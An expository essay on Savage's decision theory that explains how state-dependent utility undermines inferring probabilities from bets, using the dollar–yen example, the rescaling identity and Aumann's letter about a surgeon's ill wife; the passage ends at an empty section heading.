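# The dollar–yen example and state-dependent utility in Savage's decision theory

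## How Savage's theory infers probabilities from choices

A woman who would rather get ten dollars if one horse wins than if another does seems to think the first horse is more likely to win. If enough of her choices are consistent, perhaps an observer can infer a probability for each horse from them. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, gave the best-known argument that this is possible. In 1990, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane described an agent who follows all of Savage's rules, but whose bets in dollars yield one set of probabilities and whose bets in yen yield another. Their example shows that the inferred probabilities depend on which prize the observer assumes has the same value whatever happens.

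### States, prizes and acts

In Savage's theory, a state is a complete way the relevant part of the world might be, and an event is a set of states. A prize is what the agent receives in a given state. Savage calls it a "consequence", which he defines broadly as "anything that may happen to the person". An act is a function that assigns a prize to every state, and a bet is a simple act.

Savage illustrates this with an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and the cook has to decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

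| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed | five-egg omelet |

A constant act gives the same prize in every state. None of the three acts in the table is constant, since throwing the egg away wastes a good egg in one of the two states. A constant act might give a clean six-egg omelet whether or not the sixth egg is rotten, but the cook has no way to do this. The theory still includes constant acts because it uses them to define preference between prizes: an agent prefers prize x to prize y if they prefer getting x in every state to getting y in every state.

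The theory evaluates an act f by its expected utility, the utility of its prize in each state weighted by the probability of that state:

EU(f) = Σ p(s) · u(f(s)), summing over all states s.

A probability p and a utility u together represent the agent if these sums rank acts as the agent does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a six-egg omelet is worth 10 to the cook, the same omelet with a saucer to wash 9, a five-egg omelet with a saucer to wash 7, and no omelet 0. If p is the cook's probability that the egg is good, breaking it into the bowl beats using the saucer only if 10p > 9p + 7(1 − p). An observer who knew these utilities and saw the cook use the bowl could therefore infer that p is above 7/8. But if the cook hardly minds losing the eggs, and no omelet is worth 5 rather than 0, the same choice implies only that p is above 2/3. The observer cannot infer the probability without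 knowing the utilities.

### From bets to probabilities

Savage got around this by looking at choices in which the utilities cancel out. Suppose a man has a brown egg and a white egg, both unbroken. An experimenter offers him a dollar if he can name one that turns out to be good, and promises to replace both eggs afterwards with two that are guaranteed to be good, so that his breakfast doesn't depend on the answer. If he names the brown egg, he considers it more likely to be good than the white one.

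In general, write xAy for the act that pays x if event A occurs and y if it does not. Where x is the better prize, A is more likely than B for the agent if they prefer xAy to xBy, that is, if they would rather have the better prize ride on A. In terms of expected utility the difference between the two bets is

[p(A) − p(B)] · [u(x) − u(y)],

which is positive exactly when p(A) is greater than p(B). The utilities cancel, but only because the formula gives x the same utility in A as in B.

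Two of Savage's seven postulates are there to make this definition work. (Below, ≽ means "is at least as good as" and ≻ means "is better than".) The third, P3, says that learning that an event has occurred never changes the ranking of prizes:

P3: for any prizes x and y, any act h and any non-null event A, xAh ≽ yAh if and only if x ≽ y.

Here xAh is the act that pays x if A occurs and whatever h pays otherwise, and an event is null if the agent does not care what an act pays when it occurs. P3 rules out the preferences of someone who would rather own a bathing suit than a tennis racket but reverses that preference on hearing that a planned picnic will be nowhere near water. Savage gave this example himself and kept the postulate by redescribing the prizes.

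The fourth postulate says that which event an agent prefers to bet on does not depend on the stakes:

P4: if x ≻ y and x′ ≻ y′, then xAy ≽ xBy if and only if x′Ay′ ≽ x′By′.

Savage thought it would be unreasonable for the man with the two eggs to switch from the brown egg to the white one because the prize had shrunk from a dollar to a penny. He conceded that someone might switch when the prize rose from a penny to a dollar, because they hadn't thought seriously about the choice for a penny. He set this case aside by pretending that thinking takes no effort.

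P4 also rules out some preferences that P3 allows. Suppose a patient gives herself a 45 per cent chance of being well next year and a 55 per cent chance of being ill. Ten dollars have a utility of 1 for her in either state, but ten thousand dollars have a utility of 100 if she is well and only 50 if she is ill. She prefers more money in both states, so P3 holds. When the prize is ten dollars, she bets on illness (an expected utility of 0.55 against 0.45), but when it is ten thousand, she bets on health (45 against 27.5). P4 forbids this reversal. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, show that Savage's system without P4 characterises agents whose utility may vary with the state.

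P3 does not need to be a separate assumption. Hartmann (2020), in *Savage's P3 is Redundant*, derived it from the other postulates. Frahm and Hartmann (2023), in *Erratum to “Savage’s P3 Is Redundant”*, later restated P5 and P6, but the derivation still holds. Savage's agent must satisfy P3 whether it is assumed or derived.

These comparisons order events from less to more likely. To get numerical probabilities, Savage adds a postulate (P6) requiring that the states divide finely enough, as they would if the agent could also bet on long sequences of coin tosses.

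The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti had earlier used a more direct way to measure probability, which was to ask for a fair price. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, explain the method with a ticket that pays $100 if some event occurs. John names a price for the ticket, and Patrick then decides whether John must buy it or sell it at that price. If John thinks the event has a one-in-four chance, the ticket is worth $25 to him. If he names $10, he may have to sell it for $10, and if he names more than $25, he may have to overpay. He therefore names $25, and dividing that price by the $100 payout gives his probability.

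For John's fair price for a bet to equal his probability, the stakes must be small enough that the value of money to him is proportional to its amount. A dollar must also be worth the same to him whether or not the event occurs. If it is worth k times as much to him when the event occurs, his fair price c for a ticket that pays one dollar in that case satisfies p · k · (1 − c) = (1 − p) · c, where p is his probability for the event. With p = 1/2 and k = 2, c is 2/3, so an observer who treats the price as his probability would wrongly infer 2/3 instead of 1/2.

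In 1963, Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann made the measurement easier by letting acts pay out in lotteries with known chances, such as spins of a roulette wheel. If an agent is indifferent between receiving a prize if A occurs and receiving the same prize with a 30 per cent chance on the wheel, the method sets p(A) at 0.3. The wheel replaces Savage's fine division of states, but the calculation still assumes that the prize is worth the same whether or not A occurs. Frank Ramsey's earlier method starts from an "ethically neutral" event, one the agent does not care about in itself. It also assumes equal value across states, as Baccelli points out in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (2019).

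### The rescaling identity

Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy all his postulates, then a probability p and a utility u represent those preferences. Under the theorem's uniqueness clause, p is unique and u is fixed except for its scale and zero point, so any other admissible utility has the form a·u + b, with a greater than 0. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, calls this clause correct but "significantly incomplete", because it establishes that p is unique only among alternatives whose utility is also state-independent, meaning that a prize is worth the same whichever state obtains. The clause therefore does not show that a complete record of someone's choices would settle their probabilities.

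Allow utility to vary with the state and the rivals are easy to construct. For simplicity, take a finite number of states. Choose any probability q that is positive wherever p is, and define a new utility that depends on the state s as well as on the prize x:

v(x, s) = [p(s)/q(s)] · u(x).

Now compute the expected utility of any act f with q and v in place of p and u:

Σ q(s) · v(f(s), s) = Σ q(s) · [p(s)/q(s)] · u(f(s)) = Σ p(s) · u(f(s)).

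The q's cancel, so every act has the same expected utility as before. The pair (q, v) therefore ranks all acts as (p, u) does, and choices between acts cannot be evidence for one pair over the other.

Baccelli gives an example with two states, in which the original probabilities are p = (1/2, 1/2) and the new ones are q = (1/3, 2/3). Dividing p by q gives the factors by which utilities must be multiplied, which are 3/2 in the first state and 3/4 in the second. Suppose an act's prizes have utility 12 in the first state and 4 in the second. With p, its expected utility is 12/2 + 4/2 = 8. With q, the prizes have utilities 18 and 3, and the expected utility is still 18/3 + (2 × 3)/3 = 8. An agent with these preferences is indifferent to which state gives the better prize. The usual conclusion is that the agent finds the states equally likely, but the agent might instead think the first state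 half as likely as the second and value every prize twice as much there.

The adjustments can be large. If Savage's method assigns an agent probabilities of 9/10 and 1/10, rescaling with factors of 9/5 and 1/5 makes both probabilities 1/2. Baccelli observes that one could ascribe the same uniform probability in this way to every agent who satisfies the postulates, however differently they bet.

The uniqueness clause still holds if utility is assumed to be state-independent. For v to be state-independent, the ratio p(s)/q(s) must be the same in every state, and since p and q each sum to 1, that ratio must be 1, so q = p. The remaining question is what justifies this assumption about utility.

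P3 and P4 do not rule out q and v as the agent's real probability and utility, because they are conditions on preferences, and the preferences are identical under both pairs. Multiplying all utilities within a state by a positive factor cannot reverse the ranking of prizes in that state, and P3 concerns only that ranking. It also cannot violate P4 by making the event the agent prefers to bet on depend on the size of the prize, because the factor is the same for large and small prizes. The patient above violated P4 because illness halved the value of a large sum but did not change the value of a small one. If illness had halved the value of every sum, her bets would have satisfied both conditions, and an observer would have inferred that her probability of being well was 0.45/(0.45 + 0.275), or about 62 per cent, instead of 45 per cent.

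State-independent preference, the pattern of choice that P3 and P4 describe, therefore does not imply state-independent utility. The postulates guarantee that some state-independent utility represents the agent's preferences, but not that this utility is the agent's own. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* traces the gap to constant acts. Savage's method assumes that an act that pays the same prize in every state also gives the same utility in every state, which the axioms do not imply. A stricter postulate about preferences would not help, because the two probability–utility pairs rank all acts the same way.

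Within any state that is not null, the rescaling preserves the ranking of prizes and the ranking of the differences between their utilities. It also preserves attitude to risk, which economists measure, for prizes in money, by −u″(x)/u′(x), because the constant factor multiplies both numerator and denominator and cancels. Baccelli concludes that choices essentially identify what the agent wants but leave what the agent believes essentially unidentified. Choices determine the product p(s) · u(x) for each state and prize, up to scale and zero point, but not how to split it into a probability and a utility.

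How much this matters depends partly on what the probability is for. Savage hoped his notion of "more probable" matched ordinary usage, but he wanted it "judged by the contribution it makes to the theory of decision", and both pairs of probabilities and utilities rank acts the same way. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants the probability to describe a state of mind. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* takes this view, arguing that representations which determine the same preferences can still differ psychologically.

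The point was published long before the dollar–yen example. The economist Jacques Drèze made it in 1961, in work that also dealt with agents who can influence which state occurs. The statistician Herman Rubin presented it in a 1964 lecture, and in a 1987 paper he derived a rule for rational choice from weaker axioms than Savage's and found that utility and probability could not be separated. Arrow (1973), in *Optimal Insurance and Generalized Deductibles*, encountered the problem in insurance, where the value of income may depend on the misfortune a policy covers. In the 1974 version, he took the probabilities of the states as given and held that observation alone could not uniquely separate such a buyer's tastes from their beliefs.

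## The dollar–yen example and the eliciting of beliefs

The rescaling identity gives alternatives to Savage's probability, but the utility paired with each can look contrived, as if it varied across states only to offset the change in the probabilities. An observer might reasonably prefer the pair whose utility is the same in every state. But the example in Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane's *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) has two such pairs.

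### One set of bets, two probabilities

Suppose a trader does not know which of three states will obtain. An observer offers her bets that each pay in only one state. The sums are small enough that twice as much money is worth twice as much to her. She is indifferent among the three bets in the table that pay in dollars, and also among the three that pay in yen.

| | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
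| Dollar bets | $1 | $1 | $1 |
| Yen bets | ¥100 | ¥125 | ¥150 |
| Probability inferred from the dollar bets | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Probability inferred from the yen bets | 15/37 (0.405) | 12/37 (0.324) | 10/37 (0.270) |

The dollar bets all have the same prize, so if she is indifferent between them, the three states must have the same probability. With the yen bets, indifference means that

100 · q(s1) = 125 · q(s2) = 150 · q(s3).

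The probabilities are therefore in the ratio 1/100 : 1/125 : 1/150, or 15 : 12 : 10, and dividing by 37 makes them sum to 1.

An observer who saw only the dollar bets would conclude that she finds the three states equally likely. Someone who saw only the yen bets would conclude that she finds s1 one and a half times as likely as s3. Her preferences are still consistent if she can change money freely once the rate is known. The states are exchange rates, with a dollar buying ¥100 in s1, ¥125 in s2 and ¥150 in s3, so ¥150 in s3 is the same as $1 in s3, and the yen bets are the same three bets as the dollar bets. She would have contradicted herself only if she had been indifferent among the bets in one currency but not in the other.

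In general, let r(s) be the number of yen a dollar buys in state s. A yen is then worth 1/r(s) dollars in that state, and if p is the probability inferred from dollar bets, the probability inferred from yen bets is

q(s) = [p(s)/r(s)] / Σ [p(t)/r(t)], summing over all states t.

The two agree only if the exchange rate is the same in every state to which p gives a positive probability.

Asking the trader what a sure dollar is worth to her in yen does not show which probabilities are hers, because both sets give the same answer. With the dollar probabilities, a sure yen is worth the average of 1/100, 1/125 and 1/150 of a dollar, or about 0.822 cents, which makes a dollar worth ¥121.62. With the yen probabilities, a sure dollar is an act that pays ¥100, ¥125 or ¥150, and its expected value is (15 × 100 + 12 × 125 + 10 × 150)/37, also ¥121.62. The answer changes only if the probabilities from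 one pair are combined with the utilities from the other. Someone who used the dollar probabilities to average the yen amounts would get ¥125, a price the trader would refuse to pay for a dollar.

### Why state-independence does not pick out a probability

In the pair inferred from yen bets, a dollar is worth 0.82 times as much as ¥121.62 in s1, 1.03 times as much in s2 and 1.23 times as much in s3. These ratios are the factors p(s)/q(s) in the rescaling identity. In the pair inferred from dollar bets, the value of a yen falls from one cent in s1 to two thirds of a cent in s3. So each pair has a utility that is state-independent for one currency and state-dependent for the other. Savage's uniqueness clause requires the pair with the state-independent utility, but which pair that is depends on the currency chosen. If the trader can also bet on coin tosses, so that P6 holds, her preferences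 satisfy all of Savage's postulates whether the prizes are all in dollars or all in yen.

Once both currencies are on offer, no utility is state-independent for all the prizes. The trader is indifferent between a sure dollar and a sure ¥121.62, so a state-independent utility would have to value them equally in every state. But she prefers the dollar in s3, where it buys ¥150, and the yen in s1. This violates P3, because her ranking of the two prizes changes with the state. *The Effect of Exchange Rates on Statistical Decisions* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane 2011; final version 2013) makes the same argument with dollars and euros.

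Bets across the two currencies do not show which probability is hers. If an observer asked how many yen in s2 she would accept in place of a dollar in s2, she would answer ¥125, which is the exchange rate the observer already knew. Schervish and colleagues prove more generally that, within any state, the ratio between the utilities of two such prizes is the same in every probability–utility pair that represents the agent.

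There are more than two candidates. They call an act a "numeraire" if it is better than the status quo in every state, or worse than it in every state, and show that for each numeraire there is exactly one probability–utility pair in which its value is the same in every state. A dollar and a yen are both numeraires, and so is a voucher that pays $1.50 in s1 and 75 cents in the other two states. An observer who treated the voucher as the constant prize would infer probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 from the same preferences. The voucher is an odd standard of value, but it is hard to reject the yen for that reason.

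Two traders could make all these bets and still disagree about the exchange rate. Suppose that one spends her money in New York, where prices are steady in dollars, and finds the three rates equally likely. The other spends hers in Osaka, where prices are steady in yen, and thinks 15/37, 12/37 and 10/37 are the right probabilities. They would accept and refuse exactly the same bets. An observer who knew where they shopped could make a good guess at which probabilities belonged to whom, but would be relying on something other than the bets. (Money is of course not an ultimate prize, an objection that matters for Savage's answer to Aumann.)

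Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane compare the choice of currency with Henri Poincaré's treatment of rigid rods. People measure space by laying rods end to end, and their conclusions about its geometry depend on assuming that a rod keeps its length when moved. Poincaré imagined a world that is hot at the centre and cold at the edge, where everything, including the inhabitants, shrinks as it moves outwards. The inhabitants would never reach the edge, and would conclude that their space was infinite and non-Euclidean. Someone who held that the rods shrink could explain the same measurements with Euclidean geometry. Treating the dollar as constant in value is like treating a certain rod as rigid, because the measurements depend on that assumption and so cannot test it. The comparison is less apt in one respect, because Poincaré thought the choice of geometry was a convention, whereas the trader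 may well have a definite opinion about exchange rates. In that case, one of the inferred distributions could be right and the other wrong.

### What a questioner gets wrong

Suppose that she finds the three rates equally likely and that a dollar is worth the same to her in every state. A questioner who knows none of this uses de Finetti's method and asks for her fair price, in yen, for a ticket that pays ¥150 in s3. Both pay what they owe after the rate is known.

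The ticket is worth a dollar in s3 and nothing otherwise, so to her it is worth a third of a dollar. Each yen she hands over costs her 0.822 cents on average, so her fair price is 33.3/0.822, or ¥40.54. Although she has answered honestly and made no mistake, the questioner divides this price by 150 and records her probability as 0.27 instead of 1/3.

The questioner has no way to notice the error. She would also pay ¥40.54 for ¥100 in s1 or for ¥125 in s2, so the recorded probabilities are 0.405, 0.324 and 0.270, which sum to 1 up to rounding. The traditional argument for fair prices, the Dutch book argument, is that if someone's prices violate the laws of probability, a bookmaker can sell them a set of bets on which they are certain to lose. Both her yen prices and her dollar prices satisfy those laws.

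A bookmaker cannot guarantee himself a profit from the difference between the two either. Suppose he buys a ticket for ¥150 in s3 from her for ¥40.54, and sells her a ticket for $1 in s3 for 33.3 cents. The tickets cancel out, so he has exchanged ¥40.54 for 33.3 cents. He loses 7.2 cents in s1, but gains 0.9 cents in s2 and 6.3 cents in s3. *When Fair Betting Odds Are Not Degrees of Belief* is the title of another 1990 paper by the same three authors. The Dutch book argument may show that fair odds ought to be probabilities, but it doesn't show that they are the probabilities the person believes.

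The size of the error depends on how much the value of the prize varies. If the three possible rates were ¥120, ¥121 and ¥122, the yen bets would give probabilities of 0.336, 0.333 and 0.331, and hardly anyone would care about the difference. The method goes badly wrong when the event itself greatly changes what the prize is worth. The currency makes no difference to bets on an event unrelated to exchange rates, such as rain in Lima.

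Forecasters are often paid by a scoring rule, a formula that rewards accurate probabilities. One common rule fines a forecaster in proportion to (1 − x)² if the event occurs and to x² if it does not, where x is the probability they reported. If the value of money does not vary, the expected fine is smallest when x is their actual probability. But suppose the trader has to pay her fines in yen. When forecasting s3, she minimises

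(1/3) · (1/150) · (1 − x)² + [(1/3) · (1/100) + (1/3) · (1/125)] · x²,

and the minimum is at x = 10/37. She reports 0.27 again. If the fines were in dollars, she would report 1/3.

Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, points out that scoring rules have trouble with forecasters who are not risk-neutral, and that state-dependent utility is a harder problem. One remedy for the first problem is to pay people in chances of winning a fixed prize, because a 20 per cent chance is worth twice as much as a 10 per cent chance to anyone who maximises expected utility. Schervish and colleagues use a construction of this kind, which they trace to a 1961 paper by Smith, to build a currency in which utility is always linear. This does not solve the problem of state-dependent utility, because the prize may be worth more in one state than in another.

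*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) defines an elicitation mechanism as any rule that takes a person's reported probabilities and assigns a prize to each state. The rescaling identity implies that no such rule is guaranteed to reveal the person's actual beliefs unless one assumes that utility is state-independent. Most of the literature on elicitation tacitly makes this assumption, which the paper describes as the person having "no stakes" in the states.

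Experts often have a stake in what they are experts on. Baccelli describes a foreigner who needs to know who will win an election in a remote country and consults a local expert. The expert is sure that a certain candidate will win, but thinks his victory would be such a disaster that money would no longer matter to her. She will therefore always prefer a bet that pays if he loses, however unlikely she thinks that is, and the foreigner will conclude that the candidate has no chance.

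This is an extreme case, because his victory is a null event for her. Savage's theory gives every null event a probability of zero, although the expert is indifferent for a different reason. Her preferences can still satisfy all of Savage's postulates. Baccelli shows that an agent's probability for a null state could be any number below 1. If a state is not null, it follows only that its probability is above zero. The problem matters in practice to insurers, who rely on expert opinion about rare catastrophes because they have few statistics on them. It could also mislead anyone who combines the forecasts of several experts. If two experts hold the same beliefs about exchange rates and both value dollars constantly, but one is paid in dollars and the other in yen, they will appear to disagree.

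### Statistical decisions

Statisticians choose between decisions by comparing losses, and usually treat a loss as a number without a unit. Schervish and colleagues show that the choice of unit can change how the decisions rank. Their example has two states, two possible decisions, a and b, and two currencies, C1 and C2. The loss is payable in C1. One unit of C2 is worth half a unit of C1 in state 1 and two units of C1 in state 2.

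| Decision | Loss in C1, state 1 | Loss in C1, state 2 | Loss in C2, state 1 | Loss in C2, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The minimax rule is to choose the decision whose worst loss is smallest. In C1 that is b and in C2 it is a, in each case with a worst loss of 1 against 2 for the other decision. The choice switches even though, for each decision and state, the losses in the two currencies are worth exactly the same. It also switches for a Bayesian who gives each state a probability of 1/2, since the expected losses are 1.25 for a and 1 for b in C1, but 1 for a and 1.25 for b in C2.

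The Bayesian mistakenly uses the same probabilities with both currencies. If 1/2 and 1/2 are right for losses in C1, then the probabilities for losses in C2 are in the ratio (1/2 × 1/2) : (1/2 × 2), so they are 1/5 and 4/5. The expected losses in C2 are then 1 for a and 0.8 for b, and b is the better decision in either currency. A statistician who infers someone's probabilities from dollar bets and then uses them to minimise losses in yen makes the same mistake, and may recommend a decision that the person would reject.

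A follower of the minimax rule has no probabilities to correct. The rule treats one unit of loss as equally serious in every state, which cannot be true of both dollars and yen, and according to Schervish and colleagues it has no way to account for the difference. They conclude that, for a Bayesian, no single subjective probability is right for every problem regardless of how the losses are paid.

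### Savage's small worlds

Savage himself came across a version of the problem in 1954, when he worried that real decisions never involve prizes in his strict sense. In his example, Jones is deciding whether to spend a thousand dollars on a sedan, spend it on a convertible, or keep the money. The convertible's value to Jones depends on whether he gets a long holiday somewhere warm, whether someone in his family falls ill, and much else, although it is natural to treat the car as a definite prize. In the "grand world" that includes all these uncertainties, owning the convertible is an act. Jones simplifies by reasoning in a "small world", where the states are coarser and he treats some grand-world acts as prizes.

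Savage asked whether a small world that satisfies his postulates must give the same probabilities and utilities as the grand world. He found, to his surprise, that the utilities always carry over but the probabilities may not. His counterexample takes the points (x, y) of a square with sides of length 1 as the grand-world states, all equally likely. The small-world states are the vertical lines in the square, so a small-world state settles x and leaves y open. The prizes are nothing at all and several multiples of a fixed positive function h(x, y), which gives the grand-world value of one unit of the prize at each point. For any small-world event B, the probability inferred from bets is

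q(B) = p(B) · E(h | B) / E(h),

where E(h) is the average value of h over the whole square and E(h | B) is its average over B. If h(x, y) = 2x, for example, the left half of the square has a probability of 1/2, but its inferred probability is only 1/4, because the prize is worth less there. All the postulates hold, since the value of every prize varies from line to line in the same proportion. Savage called a small world of this kind a "pseudo-microcosm".

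Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane attribute the error to treating h as a prize of constant value, rather than to the coarse states, each of which is a vertical line containing many points. If the states remain vertical lines but the prizes have the same grand-world value at every point, then E(h | B) equals E(h) for every event B, and the inferred probabilities are correct. If every point of the square is a separate state but the prizes are still multiples of h, the inferred probabilities are proportional to p · h, and so still wrong. The same error arises in the dollar–yen example, which has no coarse states. If dollars have constant value, yen are multiples of the function h(s) = 1/r(s), and Savage's formula gives 15/37, 12/37 and 10/37.

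Describing the states in more detail therefore doesn't solve the problem. Someone still has to say which prizes keep their value across those states, in the grand world as well as in a small one. Savage measured grand-world prizes directly in units of utility, and so took for granted that their value is constant across states.

Savage saw that two truly constant prizes would be enough to rule out the error, but admitted that the idea of such a prize "takes the grand world pretty seriously", a point he owed to a conversation with Francesco Brambilla. He thought there was little risk of being misled in practice, but he could not find a usable test and called this "ground for caution". He felt safe with a lottery in which numbered tickets are drawn from a drum, because the number drawn normally has no bearing on what a car or a thousand dollars is worth to the winner. More precisely, the draw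 has to be statistically independent of the grand-world value of the prizes. But independence is defined in terms of the grand-world probabilities, which the bets were supposed to reveal, and Savage could only say that a simpler description of it would be desirable.

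## Aumann's letter to Savage and Savage's reply

In January 1971, Robert Aumann wrote to Savage about a man whose wife is gravely ill and needs an operation (Aumann 1987, *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*). Money may be worth less to the man if she dies, so his bets on the operation may not show how likely he thinks she is to survive. Savage replied on 27 January. Jacques Drèze published both letters in 1987 in his *Essays on Economic Decisions under Uncertainty*.

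Aumann only sketched the case. Baccelli later worked it out in four versions, which differ in how the man would react to his wife's death.

### Four husbands

Baccelli's Mr Smith is a surgeon. His wife wants his expert opinion before she decides whether to have the operation, which will either cure or kill her. She asks a decision theorist to infer his opinion from his bets, with prizes of up to $100. In every version, x dollars have a utility of x for him if she lives.

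| Husband | Utility of x dollars if she dies | His probability that she dies | Does he satisfy P3 and P4? | What his bets suggest about her death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √x | 1/2 | Only P3 | Depends on the stakes |
| Ascetic | −x | 1/3 | Only P4 | Less likely than something impossible |
| Devastated | The same for every x | 1/2 | Both | Probability 0 |
| Downhearted | x/2 | 1/2 | Both | Probability 1/3 |

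The cautious husband would take fewer risks without his wife's support. Suppose someone draws a ball from a bag with one red ball and four white ones. The first bet pays if his wife lives and the ball is red, which has a probability of 1/10, and the second pays if she dies. When the prize is $100, he prefers the first bet, which has an expected utility of 1/10 × 100 = 10, to the second, which has an expected utility of 1/2 × √100 = 5. When the prize is $9, he prefers the second bet, because its expected utility is 1/2 × √9 = 1.5 and that of the first is 1/10 × 9 = 0.9.

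This violates P4, which requires that the stakes not affect which event someone prefers to bet on. Savage's method, unlike de Finetti's, allows any attitude to risk, but the attitude has to be the same in every state. As Baccelli points out, rationality does not require this, since a man can rationally become more cautious when his wife dies.

The ascetic husband would devote himself to prayer if his wife died, and would then rather have no money. He still prefers a sure dollar to nothing, because its expected utility is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, so his preference reverses if she dies, which violates P3. He satisfies P4, because raising the stakes multiplies the difference between any two of his bets by the same positive factor. But the resulting order of events can't be an order of probabilities, because a one-dollar bet on her death has an expected utility of −1/3, and he would rather bet on something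 impossible. If an observer calculated probabilities by dividing the value of each bet by the value of a sure dollar, survival would get 2 and death −1.

The ascetic husband violates both P3 and P7. Baccelli takes P3 to be the only postulate he violates, but Hartmann later derived P3 from the other postulates, so the husband must violate one of those too. Savage added P7 to cover acts with infinitely many prizes. It implies that an act is at least as good as getting nothing if every prize it might yield is at least as good as getting nothing. An act that pays nothing if his wife lives and $100 if she dies meets this condition, since he would accept a sure $100. But its expected utility is −33.3, so he would turn it down.

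The husband thinks his wife's chances of surviving are even, but if she died he would enjoy everything half as much. A one-dollar bet on her survival is therefore worth 1/2 to him, and a one-dollar bet on her death is worth 1/4. From this two-to-one ratio, the decision theorist wrongly infers that he gives her a 2/3 chance of living and a 1/3 chance of dying. His fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if she dies is 33.3 cents, and he is indifferent between $1 if she lives and $2 if she dies. A man who valued money equally in both states and really gave her a two-thirds chance would make exactly the same bets. The yen example has the same problem, because yen are also worth less in some states than in others.

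### Null events

If his wife died, nothing would matter to the husband any more, and every sum of money would have the same utility for him. He is therefore indifferent between a bet on her death and a bet on something impossible. Her death is a null event for him, like the election result that the local expert dreaded. The decision theorist would infer from this indifference that the husband is certain she will survive.

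Bets do not settle even which states have a probability of zero. Baccelli showed that a null state can have any probability below 1, contrary to Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane's statement that the probability–utility pairs that fit an agent's preferences are "constrained solely by probability-0 (null) states". If money has a constant utility for the husband when his wife dies, her death contributes the same amount to the expected utility of every act and so cannot affect how he ranks them. His bets then fit a probability of 1/2 or 99/100 for her death as well as 0.

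Baccelli calls an event "cognitively null" if the agent gives it a probability of zero, and "conatively null" if the agent does not care what they receive when it occurs. Savage described null events as "virtually impossible", which fits only the first kind. He did recognise the second kind in one case, when every event is null. The agent is then indifferent between all acts, and Savage thought the natural interpretation was that they don't care what happens to them. He ruled this case out with P5, which requires the agent to prefer some prize to another.

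The devastated husband is indifferent in the same way, but only about the states in which his wife dies. A stronger version of P5 could require a strict preference within every logically possible event, but then an agent could not give any such event zero probability. The stronger postulate would also contradict the rest of Savage's theory, which has infinitely many states, each null on its own.

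### Describing the prize in full

Savage replied to Aumann that a sum of money does not completely describe a prize. "$50 and she has survived" and "$50 and she has died" are different prizes, so it is not surprising if the husband values them differently.

Savage had already used this idea in 1954, to deal with a case in which a person's choice between a bathing suit and a tennis racket depends on where a picnic will be. He held that buying either one is an act, and that the prizes are its possible results, such as "a refreshing swim with friends", or sitting on the beach with a new racket while one's friends swim. Finding out where the picnic will be changes which of these results the person can expect, but not which they prefer.

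The argument generalizes. If something is worth more to a person in one state than in another, the states must differ in some way that the person cares about. For Savage, a prize is anything that may happen to the person, so its description should include that difference. Once the description includes everything the person cares about, the prize's value cannot vary between states. The trader, for example, wants dollars and yen for what she can buy with them. If the prizes were meals and holidays instead, it would not matter which currency kept its value.

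With prizes like these, an observer could use bets to learn what the devastated husband believes. Suppose the observer could offer him his wife's return to health whether the operation succeeded or failed. Let having her back be worth 1 to him and losing her 0. One act gives her back only if the operation succeeds, and another only if it fails. Each has an expected utility of 1/2, so he is indifferent, and the observer correctly infers that he finds success and failure equally likely. Failure is no longer a null event, because he cares enormously whether he gets her back if the operation fails.

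The rescaling identity still applies to these choices, so an observer could suppose that having her back was worth more in one state than in the other and adjust the probabilities to match. But if the description included everything he cared about, it would be much harder to say why the value should differ.

### Impossible acts

Nobody can offer the husband his wife alive and well after an operation that has killed her. Aumann had complained about such acts in his letter. Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, quotes his example of a "nonsensical" act: "You get sunshine if it rains, and rain otherwise". Savage replied that he found this "fanciful" but not nonsense. He could imagine that the wife "dies medically and yet is restored in good health to her husband". He was willing to put up with such acts "until something better comes along".

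It is hard for the theory to do without acts that assign prizes to states where they cannot occur. Suppose there are two states, the wife's survival and her death, and two sums of money, $0 and $50. If each prize specifies both the sum and whether she lives, there are four prizes and 16 ways of assigning them to the two states. Each prize matches its state in only four of these acts, and none of the four is constant. If the theory allows only these four, no prize is available in both states, so the husband cannot choose whether to stake the same prize on his wife's survival or on her death. Savage uses that choice to infer which event the husband considers more likely. If the theory allows all 16, it can compare the two events, but only through choices that nobody will ever face.

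Savage might not have minded this much. He distrusted asking people directly how likely they find something, and thought a state of mind that could be expressed only in words was "extraneous to our main interest". But he accepted asking people what they *would* do in a given situation, and considered this the right method when someone uses the theory to check the consistency of their own decisions. The husband could answer questions about his wife's miraculous return, but his answers would be a much less reliable guide to his beliefs than an actual bet, because he would have no practice in making such choices and nothing to lose by answering carelessly.

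Schipper considers three ways of dealing with impossible acts and finds that each limits what choices can reveal about beliefs. The first is to keep only the states in which every prize is available. This treats the other states as having probability zero, although nothing in the agent's behaviour shows that they do. The second is to keep all the states but only the possible acts. If every possible act gives the same prize in some state, that state is null however likely the agent thinks it is. The third is to keep the impossible acts, as Savage did. Schipper points out that people sometimes sign contradictory contracts, but it is unclear how an experimenter could offer a choice between impossible acts.

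Baccelli also objects that redescribing the prizes removes state-dependent utility altogether. P3 and P4 are meant to be conditions that a person's preferences might fail to satisfy. If every violation shows only that someone has described the prizes too briefly, then no preference could count against P3 or P4. Economists who study insurance also need a theory that can describe ordinary cases in which the value of money depends on a person's health.

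### Fewer constant acts

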